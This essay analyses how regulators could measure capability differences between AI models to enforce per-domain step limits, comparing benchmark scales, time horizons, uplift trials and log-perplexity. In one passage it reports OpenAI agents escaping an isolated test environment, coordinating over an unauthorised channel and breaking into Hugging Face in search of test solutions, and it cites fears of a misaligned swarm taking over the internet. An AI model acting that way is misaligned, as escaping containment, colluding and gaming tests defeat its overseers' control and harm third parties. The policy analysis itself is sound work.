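# Measurement requirements for enforcing per-domain limits on AI capability jumps

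## What a per-domain step limit is and why anyone would want one

A per-domain step limit is a rule that a government, or a group of AI companies acting together, could impose on the development of AI models. It would cap how far a new model (the candidate model) could exceed the last model that passed review (the baseline model). The cap would apply separately in each domain, meaning a class of capability with its own tests, such as cyber offence or biology. A candidate that exceeded the cap in one domain would break the rule, even if its overall gain looked modest.

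Step limits are part of a wider debate about "pacing", which means slowing the growth of AI capability enough for safety work to keep up. Most proposals in that debate set a capability level that models must not pass or a time that developers must wait. A step limit instead restricts the difference in capability between two models, which is harder to measure than whether one model has passed a set level. Testers have to test both models with equal care and use a scale on which the difference between their results is meaningful.

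### The argument for small steps

The case for small steps starts from the premise that some failures allow no second attempt. A well-known statement of it is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI ruin* (2022), hosted on the site of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people in every area. Yudkowsky argues that people will have to make a sufficiently powerful AI safe on the "first critical try". He does not call the problem impossible for human scientists with a century and unlimited retries, as is usual in science. For decades, he notes, most neural networks used sigmoids, S-shaped functions that turn an artificial neuron's input into its output, and researchers settled on a simpler function, the ReLU, only much later. That delay harmed nobody, but he expects people to be working with the equivalent of sigmoids on the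 first critical try. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the case to general readers in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

One can accept the premise without sharing his pessimism. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that older high-risk industries developed their safety practices by learning from accidents. Some of the harms feared from AI, such as an AI-enabled biological weapon, could be irreversible or global, leaving no chance to learn from them. Capabilities may also improve before anyone has built adequate safeguards.

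Small steps are an attempt to restore people's ability to learn from failures. If a new system differs only slightly from one that people have already operated, its failures should be similar to those they have already seen, though somewhat worse, and people should survive them. They can then fix what went wrong before they approve the next system.

An incident in July 2026 shows what a survivable failure might look like. OpenAI agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for open AI models. METR, an independent evaluation group, found that about 1,200 agents communicated over an unauthorised channel and about 700 joined the intrusion, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the attack hurt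 nobody and did minimal economic damage. He thinks a swarm with similar misalignment and greater capabilities could have done catastrophic damage, and that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He uses the incident to argue for a slower pace in general, but it supports per-domain step limits at least as well, because he fears the same fault appearing first in a much more capable model.

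The argument depends on failures appearing while the model is still weak and on someone studying them before the next model arrives, but a small step doesn't guarantee either.

### What testers would be comparing

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, as opposed to what it tends to do. Many evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks scored in a fixed way so that models can be compared. SWE-bench asks AI systems to fix real open problems in popular open-source software. Lovely's January 2025 article *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?* reported that the top score on its verified version had risen from 4.4% to about 72% in a year. Other benchmarks are more directly related to the dangers that a step limit would address. OpenAI was running one called ExploitGym, which tests whether agents can exploit real software vulnerabilities, when its agents attacked Hugging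 Face. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported that the agents had concluded that the site might hold solutions to the test.

A model's score depends partly on its scaffold, the software around it that lets it plan, use tools and try again after a mistake. The same model may do far better with a good scaffold than with none. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability, through scaffolds, prompting, further training and a larger computing budget. In November 2024, METR published a comparison of AI agents and human experts on new machine-learning tasks. The agents won when both sides had two hours, but the median engineer won over longer periods. Lovely reports that METR's researchers had put only limited effort into setting up the agents and strongly expected better elicitation to raise their results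 considerably. A step limit compares two models, so incomplete elicitation of either one changes the apparent size of the step.

The candidate can also be a checkpoint, a copy of the model that developers save partway through training. Testers can evaluate a checkpoint while there is still time to stop training.

### The rule, and why an average will not do

Write C_d(m) for the capability of model m in domain d, and L_d for the step limit in that domain. The rule is:

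C_d(candidate) − C_d(baseline) ≤ L_d, for every domain d.

Suppose there are ten domains, each scored in points, and a candidate model gains 1 point in nine of them and 11 points in the tenth. Its average gain is 2 points, so it would pass a rule that capped the average gain at 3 points but fail one that capped the gain in each domain at 3. The difference matters little if the tenth domain is French poetry, but if it is biology, the average hides the gain that regulators wanted to see.

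Adding domains makes the problem worse. If the average gain across n domains is capped at A points, one domain can gain n × A points while the others stay the same. That is 30 points in this example, and it would be 60 with twenty domains. If scores in other domains fall, the one domain can gain even more, so a developer could in principle offset a jump in cyber offence by letting the model get worse at something harmless. The per-domain rule prevents this. It also limits the average gain, since a model that gains at most 3 points in each domain gains at most 3 on average.

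The limits need not be equal. L_d might be tight for biology and loose for translation, and a regulator could leave most domains without a limit. The choice would depend on how much harm a jump in that domain could do. A jump in one domain can be enough to cause alarm. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, describe Anthropic's Claude Mythos as a significant jump in cybersecurity skill whose release shook government and industry.

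### Four rules that people confuse

Public discussion tends to run together several rules that need different measurements.

| Rule | What it demands | What testers must establish |
|---|---|---|
| Level threshold | When a model reaches level X, the developer must act, for example by adding safeguards | Whether one model has reached X |
| Ceiling | No model may pass level X until a stated safeguard exists | Whether one model has passed X, and whether the safeguard exists |
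| Rate limit | Capability may rise by no more than a set amount per year | How far capability has risen between two dates |
| Step limit | No new model may exceed the last cleared model by more than a set amount | How large the gap between two models is |

A model can break one of these rules while obeying the others. Suppose a cyber scale has a level threshold at 50, a ceiling at 60 and a step limit of 3. A candidate that scores 48 against a baseline of 40 is below both the threshold and the ceiling, but it exceeds the step limit by 5 points. A candidate that scores 51 against a baseline of 49 stays within the step limit but crosses the threshold. A developer that starts at 40 and gains exactly 3 points with each new model passes 60 on the seventh without ever breaking the step limit, because a step limit alone doesn't cap the total score.

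A step limit does not require slower progress either, because it sets no minimum time between clearances. With a limit of 3 points, a developer that clears one model each quarter can gain at most 12 points a year. One that clears a model every week can gain 156, and one that clears a model every day can gain 1,095. If at least a time T must pass between clearances, capability can rise no faster than L_d divided by T over the long run, and this bound disappears as T approaches zero. Clearances in fast succession are a serious possibility if AI systems take over AI research. In that case, Fist and Khan write, one cannot rule out jumps the size of Mythos every week or every day. A step limit would divide such a jump into smaller steps, but an automated laboratory might complete them very quickly. Testing time would slow it somewhat, but only for as long as testing stays slow.

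With a waiting time but no step limit, a developer could wait and then release a system with a capability jump of any size. The argument for small steps depends on having both a step limit and a waiting time, because people learn from a system's failures only if they have had time to see some.

The phrase "speed limit" has blurred these distinctions. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that in September Amodei compared a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, with the SALT treaties on nuclear missiles. Those treaties capped the number of launchers, which makes them closer to a ceiling. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that by November his speed limit had become a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before developers could use a much more capable model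 to advance its successors. A waiting period does not limit how much better the successor may be.

### How things stand in late 2026

Laboratory heads now discuss pacing openly. Amodei and more than 1,200 other employees of frontier AI companies have signed a statement asking the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development, though The Decoder notes that it does not call for a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed Amodei's September call. In November, Amodei outlined principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Diario TI reports that he would block models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match, but that he did not propose values for those thresholds. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has also asked for a ceiling, based partly on how well a model predicts text. He named neither a first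 limit nor a date, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. The companies' published safety frameworks rely on level thresholds. Anthropic's policy, for example, requires additional safeguards as models reach specified capability and risk thresholds, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

None of these is a per-domain step limit, though a company or legislature may have adopted one. The review of twelve company frameworks by Stelling and colleagues dates from 2025, and companies revise these documents. They report that California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and provides for fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. A step limit that a company wrote into its own framework might therefore be enforceable, although it is unclear what counts as a violation.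 The existing thresholds give little reason to expect companies to write a limit that precise. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and their thresholds often relied on words like "severe" with no measurable condition behind them.

### Danger inside a small step

The main objection to a step limit is that a small measured step may contain a large change in what a model can do. OpenAI's record offers some support for this. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's Pachocki tracks the company's models by log-perplexity, their average error in predicting the next piece of text, where lower is better. GPT-4 scored about 0.91. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year when a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results. Pachocki stresses that it was unclear beforehand which capabilities would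 appear at which values. He also expects smaller gains to bring larger leaps in capability as models approach the unknown floor of this measure.

This can happen even when the underlying skill improves smoothly. Suppose a cyberattack requires ten stages, and a model succeeds at each one independently with the same probability. At 80% per stage, it completes the whole attack about 11% of the time; at 90%, about 35% of the time. A test that scores single stages would record a step of 10 points, while the chance of completing the attack would more than triple.

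The size of a step depends on the scale used to measure it, so the choice of measure decides whether the rule works. If the measure is completed attacks, the same improvement becomes a step of 24 points, which a limit could catch. But this measure can miss improvements too, because a model that goes from 40% to 50% per stage still completes only about one attack in a thousand and appears to have barely improved. A general measure can miss far more. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on OpenAI's graph despite being almost three years apart, because nearly all the progress in that period came after the initial training that log-perplexity captures. A step limit based on log-perplexity would not have caught that progress. He also doubts how much the lower log-perplexity explains the jump in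 mathematics, since everything about the models was improving at once.

This reply seems right, and it supports testing dangerous domains directly, but it does not help with an ability that nobody has thought to test. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.70 and concedes that OpenAI may not be testing for them today. The company frameworks do little to address this problem, since most of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues reviewed scored near zero on commitments to look for unidentified risks.

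## What units a capability step is measured in

The size of a capability step depends on the scale used to measure it, and someone has to choose that scale because the models themselves don't determine which one is right. Suppose a model can do tasks that take a skilled person one hour, and its next two successors can do two-hour and four-hour tasks. The second step is twice as large as the first when measured in hours, but the two are equal when measured in doublings. A limit of one hour per step would therefore allow the two-hour model and block the four-hour model, while a limit of one doubling would allow both.

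Level thresholds mostly avoid this problem. If a regulator replaces every score with its logarithm, it can replace the threshold with its logarithm too, and the same models will cross it. A threshold only needs a scale on which better models score higher, but a step limit needs an interval scale, on which a difference of one unit means the same amount everywhere, as one degree Celsius does for temperature. Interval scales that also have a true zero are called ratio scales, and ratios between their values are meaningful. Ten metres is twice five metres, but 10°C is not twice as hot as 5°C.

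The table compares six scales that a regulator might use.

| Scale | Steps that count as equal | What the equality can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage correct | 40% to 50%, and 85% to 95% | Ten points near the top may take far more skill than ten in the middle |
| Latent capability | 130 to 135, and 150 to 155 | The intervals are equal because a statistical model assumes so |
| Time horizon, in doublings | 1 hour to 2 hours, and 8 hours to 16 | One doubling may change nothing that matters, and another may make a whole attack possible |
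| Head-to-head rating | Any two gaps that give the stronger side the same odds of winning | Odds of winning are not amounts of ability |
| Uplift ratio | 1% success to 2%, and 40% to 80% | Going from 40% to 80% adds forty times as many successes |
| Expected harm | Any two increases of $1 billion a year | The same model does more or less harm depending on who has access and how good defences are |

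### Percentage correct and latent capability

The trouble with percentages is easiest to see in the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a general score for AI models from the research group Epoch AI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted it from item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams:

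score = σ(α(C − D))

The score is the share of a benchmark that a model gets right, from 0 to 1. C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. The slope α sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty, and is high when a benchmark's tasks are about equally hard. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

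With α = 1, a rise of 1 in C takes the score from 50% to 73% if C starts equal to D, but only from 95% to 98% if C starts 3 above D. A step limit written in percentage points would therefore loosen as models improved. At the same α, going from 50% to 55% takes a rise of 0.2 in C, while going from 94% to 99% takes a rise of 1.8, so a five-point limit would allow about nine times as much latent improvement near the top of the test.

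Limiting C instead removes this distortion, but nobody can observe C directly. Ho and colleagues estimated it by collecting 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitting C, D and α to them. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, because adding the same number to every C and D leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does halving every C and D while doubling every α. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, so the one-unit rise in the example represents almost two years of progress.

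Epoch AI rescales its published index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the record in November 2026 was 174, by Claude Fable 5.2. A single score means little alone, but Epoch says that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Epoch also finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a step limit of 5 points would allow roughly four months of progress at that pace.

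These intervals are equal because the formula makes a rise of 1 in C multiply a model's odds of success by e^α, on every benchmark and from any starting point. If scores on some benchmarks follow a differently shaped curve, the step sizes change. Gregory Lewis (2026) makes this criticism at length. He thinks the choice of curve matters little for the broad trend but can alter the gap between two neighbouring models, which is what a step limit regulates.

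Epoch estimates all the scores together, so new results can slightly change the score of a model that nobody has retested. Epoch may also reconsider which two models anchor the scale. A candidate could therefore pass and later fail because of a third model's results. A regulator using such an index would have to freeze the data and the fitted formula before testing a candidate, or recalculate the scores of the candidate and the model it is compared with under rules announced beforehand.

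Epoch also publishes indices for mathematics, software engineering and cyber, which look better suited to a per-domain limit. They share a scale with the general index, so a model that scores 160 in mathematics does as well on mathematics as expected of a model with a general score of 160. But Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* warns that similar rates of increase do not show that mathematics is improving as fast as general ability, because the method scales each domain to the general index. Five points in cyber therefore equal five points in mathematics only because of this scaling, and equal limits in the two domains would not allow equal improvement in any sense that matters in practice.

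### Time horizons and head-to-head ratings

A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR times people on a set of tasks, tests models on the same tasks, and fits a curve much like the one above, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of C and the logarithm of the task's length in place of D. Time has a true zero, so one horizon can meaningfully be twice as long as another, and each doubling adds the same amount to the logarithm.

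Measuring capability steps in minutes or hours gives odd results. Lewis notes that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. That single update added 426 minutes, more than all earlier progress combined. In doublings, it was a step of about 1.3, compared with about eight to get from one minute to 293. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also uses the logarithm of the horizon, because progress looks roughly linear on that scale. Ho and colleagues found that estimated capability tracked the logarithm of METR's horizon closely (R² = 0.85), and when Epoch launched its capabilities index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon.

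A limit measured in doublings would also have to fix the success rate and the computing budget. On the 80% horizon, Lewis reports, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was about 40%, or half a doubling. A limit of one doubling would therefore have cleared Opus 4.6 at that success rate but blocked it at the other. The computing budget matters even more. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes tests by Lyptus Research in which GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours on cyber tasks with two million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and 10.5 hours with ten million. The larger budget alone raised the same model's horizon by almost 1.8 doublings.

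METR's choice of whom to time matters less if it times the same sort of people on every task. Lewis reports that METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as the people it recruited, on tasks from METR's own code. If that factor held for every task, timing the engineers instead would shrink every horizon tenfold but leave the number of doublings between two models unchanged. If METR timed experts on the long tasks and novices on the short ones, that number would change.

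A capability step can also be measured in calendar time. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares GLM-5.3, the best model on Epoch's cyber index whose weights anyone can download, with the best closed models. GLM-5.3 matched the scores that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Most people easily understand a gap in months, but the unit works better for a model that is behind than for one that sets a record. No earlier model has reached the record score, so testers would have to extrapolate a trend to say how many months ahead the new model was. A month would also represent a larger capability gain if progress sped up.

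Head-to-head ratings base their intervals on contest results. In the Elo system used in chess, a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64%, whether the players are beginners or masters. The equation is again a logistic curve, with the opponent's rating in place of a test's difficulty. This is close to ideal for a game, since being good at chess mostly means beating people at it. Lewis has doubts even about chess, because the best programs never lose to a human, but few people would call them infinitely better. In cyber offence, testers could rate attacking models against defending ones. The ratings would then measure steps relative to those defenders, and a strong rating against today's defences might mean little against next year's. The method is harder to apply to growing a virus, which has no obvious opponent.

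### Uplift and expected harm

Uplift trials, which compare people working with a model's help to people working without it, come closer to measuring what people fear. If the assisted group does twice as well, the uplift ratio is 2. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports ratios of 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5 from Anthropic's biology trials with experts. The second ratio is just below 2, the figure Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. If the unaided groups performed equally well, the step between those models was 1.97/1.82, or about 8%. Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Anterola and colleagues note that the trials were small and came without error margins, so both the rise and the fall may be noise.

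The unaided group can distort the ratio. If it succeeds 60% of the time, even a model that raises success to 100% has a ratio of only 1.67. If the group improves because its members have better search engines, the same model appears to get worse. These trials also scored written protocols, and doubling a protocol's score does not double the chance of a working weapon.

Expected harm tries to measure the end result. For each route to harm, Anterola and colleagues multiply three numbers:

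expected harm = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts a year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. The measure is the expected annual harm summed across all routes, minus the harm that would have happened without AI. Equal intervals on this scale represent equal amounts of extra damage per year, the clearest meaning of any interval in the table. In principle, regulators could use this scale to compare domains.

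The measurement is far less clear. For cyber, Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year (90% confidence interval $100 billion to $1 trillion), and every dollar figure in their model scales with it. They say most of the other inputs are their own guesses. Their central estimate is that unrestricted public access to a model like Claude Mythos would cause $67.9 billion a year in extra harm, or about $30.7 billion if AI-assisted defence cancels three-quarters of the harm from common scams and malware. They give no figure for biology because relevant attacks have been too rare to estimate any of the three numbers.

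Even with perfect data, expected harm would depend on a model's release conditions as well as its capabilities. A company could shrink the measured step by restricting access, or enlarge it by publishing the weights, without changing what the model can do. That may be appropriate for a rule about release. A step limit on development needs to hold release conditions constant, because otherwise a developer could train a far more capable model and keep the measured step small by promising to restrict access.

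### Small gains in long chains

As the ten-stage cyberattack showed, a model's chance of completing a whole chain can rise much faster than its chance of completing each stage, and the effect grows with the length of the chain. If a task has 32 independent stages and a model completes each with probability p, it completes the whole task with probability p^32. That is about 0.08% at p = 0.80 and about 19% at p = 0.95, so a rise of 15 percentage points per stage makes completing the task roughly 245 times as likely.

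Testers could also count how many stages the model passes before its first failure. As p rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the average count rises from 4 to about 15, or from 12% of the chain to 48%. The same improvement is therefore 15 percentage points when measured by the success rate per stage, 35 by stages passed and 19 by tasks completed. The model would stay within a 16-point limit only on the first measure.

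The calculations above are only a guide to how chains behave, because real stages are not independent or equally hard, and a model that fails at one may be able to try another route. Second chances can greatly improve the odds. If a model with p = 0.80 gets two independent tries at every stage, its chance of passing each stage rises to 0.96 and its chance of finishing rises to 27%.

The Last Ones, a test run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), simulates a 32-stage attack on a corporate network. Anterola and colleagues report that Opus 4.5 completed 11 stages on average, Opus 4.6 completed 16 and Mythos completed 22. Measured in stages, the two steps were 5 and 6. But neither version of Opus finished the attack, while Mythos finished it in 3 of 10 attempts in AISI's first evaluation and 6 of 10 in a later one. Measured by the share of attempts that finished the attack, the first step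 was zero and the second was at least 30 percentage points.

Researchers had argued over this kind of pattern for years before it appeared in cyber tests. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jason Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger models had it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For instance, GPT-3 models scored near zero on some arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), when scores rose sharply.

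Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the scoring. More than 92% of the claimed cases in one large collection of tests appeared under one of two all-or-nothing measures. One of these, exact matching, gives no credit for an answer of several digits unless every digit is correct. When they gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic, the improvement looked smooth.

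The choice of measure seems to explain many sudden jumps, but probably not all of them. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found in 2024 that performance on several tests stayed at chance until a model's prediction error fell below a certain value, even with continuous measures. Schaeffer and colleagues reported in the same year that multiple-choice scores remain hard to predict even when the underlying probabilities change smoothly, because the score also depends on the probability the model assigns to each wrong answer.

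A jump that has been called a mirage can still matter for a step limit. An attacker who completes the first 31 stages but not the whole attack has still failed. If completed attacks are what people fear, a jump in completed attacks is a jump in danger, even if the model's skill at each stage improved smoothly. The number of stages reached is still useful because it rises before the first success. A regulator could reasonably limit both, using stages reached as an early warning and completed attacks as the measure of harm.

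### Whether capability has a natural scale

Lewis's objection applies to every measure. He argues that capability has no natural y-axis, meaning no scale for graphing progress on which equal distances are equal amounts of ability. A test score must reflect some trait, such as skill at answering mathematics questions, and that trait must reflect what we care about, such as being good at mathematics. Both links can be loose if we only want to rank two models, but they must be very tight if we want to say how much better one is. Someone who gets six answers right out of ten is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets four, but hardly 50% better.

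An earlier essay, *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem*, illustrates this with FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard problems. A jump of 20 percentage points means a model has solved 60 more problems. It may have become much better at mathematics, or it may have picked up one trick that solved 60 similar problems. The score is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires looking at the problems.

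Combining many benchmarks may not help, because the benchmarks are not independent of the models; designers write them to tell current models apart. Lewis points out that in Epoch's index, benchmarks released from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. He suspects that the acceleration in 2024, which appears in both the index and METR's time horizons, may partly reflect a shift towards reasoning tests just as developers began to train reasoning models. He calls his evidence far from conclusive, but if he is right, a step limit could become stricter or looser because designers changed how they write tests.

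A step limit needs a scale that everyone has agreed to and that tracks the harm people fear, but the scale does not need to measure the true amount of intelligence in a model. The law often restricts a quantity that is only loosely related to the harm. Drink-driving limits, for example, are set by blood alcohol, although impairment does not rise in exact proportion to it and varies between drivers. These limits work because people agree on the measurement and because more alcohol generally means worse driving.

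I think this reply works for narrow measures of dangerous tasks but not for general measures. Among the critics, the essay on FrontierMath's problem finds narrow measures more reliable within their own domains, and Lewis advises breaking big questions into specific ones where possible. A limit of "no more than two additional completed attacks in ten" is crude, but it is much easier to debate whether that is too high than whether 5 points of general capability is too many.

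The drink-driving comparison is imperfect because a blood alcohol limit is a threshold on a level, not on the size of a step, so it only needs a scale that ranks levels correctly. A step limit reuses the same number at each clearance, as models reach parts of the scale that nobody has examined, and a step that was harmless at the bottom may be dangerous further up. A regulator could address this by setting a new limit after each clearance, based on what a model could do if it scored a few points higher. Intervals would then not have to be equal across the whole scale, but the rule would depend more on the regulator's judgment.

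### A threshold for the rate of progress

The closest published proposal to a numerical step limit concerns the automation of AI research. Anterola and colleagues could not model the harm from this automation as they had for cyber, so they looked for a threshold that would fit the existing policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Their threshold is a model that causes AI progress to run at least five times faster than trend for at least three months.

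The figures come mainly from OpenAI's policy, which refers to achieving a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's policy refers to a doubled rate of progress. The two are less different than they sound, because a doubled rate produces one extra year of ordinary progress in a year, and a fivefold rate produces the same gain in three months.

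To measure progress they propose Epoch's index. If C_n is the score of a company's latest frontier model, C_(n−1) is the score of the one before and t_n and t_(n−1) are their release dates, the rate is:

r_n = (C_n − C_(n−1)) / (t_n − t_(n−1))

A model crosses the threshold if r_n is at least five times the baseline rate, r_0, and the two releases are at least three months apart. When releases come faster than that, testers compare the new model with an older one. The baseline is the slope of the company's scores over a fixed period, either 2018–2024 or 2024 alone. The period must be fixed because steady acceleration would keep raising a moving baseline and might never trigger the threshold.

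They tried the rule on Claude Mythos, using scores from Anthropic's internal version of the index, which are not comparable with Epoch's public ones. Opus 4.6 had come out only two months before, so they compared Mythos with Opus 4.5 instead. The score rose from 145 to 161 in 134 days, a rate of about 43.6 points a year. Their baseline rate, from two Claude models released about a year apart in 2024 and early 2025, was about 16.4 points a year. The Mythos rate was therefore 2.66 times the baseline, which did not cross the threshold.

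A step limit would have given a different result on the same numbers. Mythos was a step of 9 points from Opus 4.6, which scored 152. A limit of 5 would have blocked it no matter how long Anthropic had taken, because delaying a release lowers the rate of progress but not the size of the step. The fivefold threshold allows just over 20 points in three months on this baseline. A company that spent a year on a 40-point jump would stay well below that threshold, at about 2.4 times the baseline, but would break almost any step limit. A company that gained 4 points every two weeks would never break a 5-point step limit, even though it was progressing at more than six times the baseline. Crossing the fivefold threshold would call for stronger safeguards, whereas a model that exceeded a step limit could not go ahead.

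Anterola and colleagues argue that their index needs to capture only how fast capability changes, not its level, so it can be informative even if it misses important abilities. This is a fair reply to the objection that benchmarks are incomplete. It is a weaker reply to Lewis, because the fivefold test compares points gained in 2026 with points gained in 2024, and the ratio is wrong if the meaning of a point has changed in between.

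## Whether one general measure could replace domain tests

The fivefold threshold relies on one general index, and a step limit could do the same. A regulator would compare models on one number instead of one per domain, and would not have to decide where software engineering ends and cyber offence begins. The main options are the computing power used in training, log-perplexity, and an index that pools many benchmarks. All three take longer to saturate (stop separating the best models) than a single benchmark does. Developers can also easily track computing power and log-perplexity while a model is still training.

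A general measure could miss a large improvement in one domain because the model's overall score might barely change. Recent models provide some evidence of how much each measure would miss.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers know it roughly before they start, and it involves no test questions that could leak. For years it was also a fair guide to ability. Each GPT model was roughly a hundred times larger than the last, according to Transformer's 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

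Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 broke the pattern by using less compute than GPT-4.5 in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Many people had found GPT-4.5 disappointing despite its size. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. Under a step limit on pretraining compute, GPT-5 would have counted as a decrease from GPT-4.5.

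Developers have found ways to get more performance from the same compute. A regulator could adjust for this by using effective compute, which counts better algorithms and data as if they were extra computation, but would then have to measure how much better they are. A METR employee who writes as Tenobrus, quoted by thezvi, prefers log-perplexity to compute alone because much of the recent acceleration in AI research appears to come from using compute more efficiently.

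### How log-perplexity works

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. To calculate log-perplexity, testers take text that the model has not trained on and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p_i

N is the number of tokens in the text, and p_i is the probability the model assigned to the i-th token given the earlier ones. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 50%, 25% and 12.5% to the tokens of a three-token text. The model's log-perplexity on that text is 1.39. Its perplexity is e^1.39, or 4, so on average its uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among four equally likely tokens. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0.

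Developers can run the test on every checkpoint because the model only has to process some text, and nobody has to write questions or mark answers.

### Pachocki's proposal

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (OpenAI, 22 November 2026), Pachocki proposes log-perplexity as a shared measure for the industry. He argues that pretraining creates most of a model's intelligence, while prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results) mainly draw it out. Benchmarks from the GPT-2 and GPT-3 era were largely saturated by the time of GPT-4, but he expects progress in pretraining to remain informative.

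The figures come from a fixed set of OpenAI's own code, which the company kept out of training. The perplexities in the table are based on the assumption that OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
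| A later model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Further transformative capabilities, as yet unknown |

He proposes common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. They would then agree on the next limit. One possible milestone for moving on is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Although each limit is a ceiling, a closely spaced series would work much like a step limit, because no model could go far beyond what people had learned to monitor.

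Pachocki acknowledges four weaknesses. Companies use different training data and test texts, so their scores are hard to compare. The score does not correspond to any task that people care about. It does not reflect advances made outside pretraining. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, because every text is partly unpredictable.

An unknown floor makes a step limit hard to set, because the same fall in log-perplexity removes a larger share of the avoidable error when a model is closer to the floor. Suppose the lowest possible log-perplexity on OpenAI's code is 0.60. A fall of 0.02 from 0.91 to 0.89 then removes about 6% of the error that a model could still avoid, while an equal fall from 0.70 to 0.68 removes 20%. A regulator could correct for this by limiting the share of avoidable error that each new model removes, but that requires knowing the floor. If the floor were 0.50, the second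 fall would remove only 10%.

How much time a fixed step allows also depends on the speed of progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's series of 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A limit of 0.02 would therefore have allowed eleven months of progress at the old pace but less than seven weeks at the new one. A step limit should work this way, because developers then have to stop for review more often when models improve faster. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, with a smaller contribution from AI systems doing research.

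### Progress after pretraining

The best counter-example is the flat stretch from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 that thezvi noticed on OpenAI's chart. OpenAI's models improved greatly in those years through reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering. The chart does not show this improvement because reasoning training comes after pretraining. SWE-bench scores also leapt during this period, as Lovely reported.

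Pachocki would presumably reply that reasoning training only drew out abilities GPT-4 already had. Even if that is right, a regulator needs to know what a model can do once someone has drawn out its abilities.

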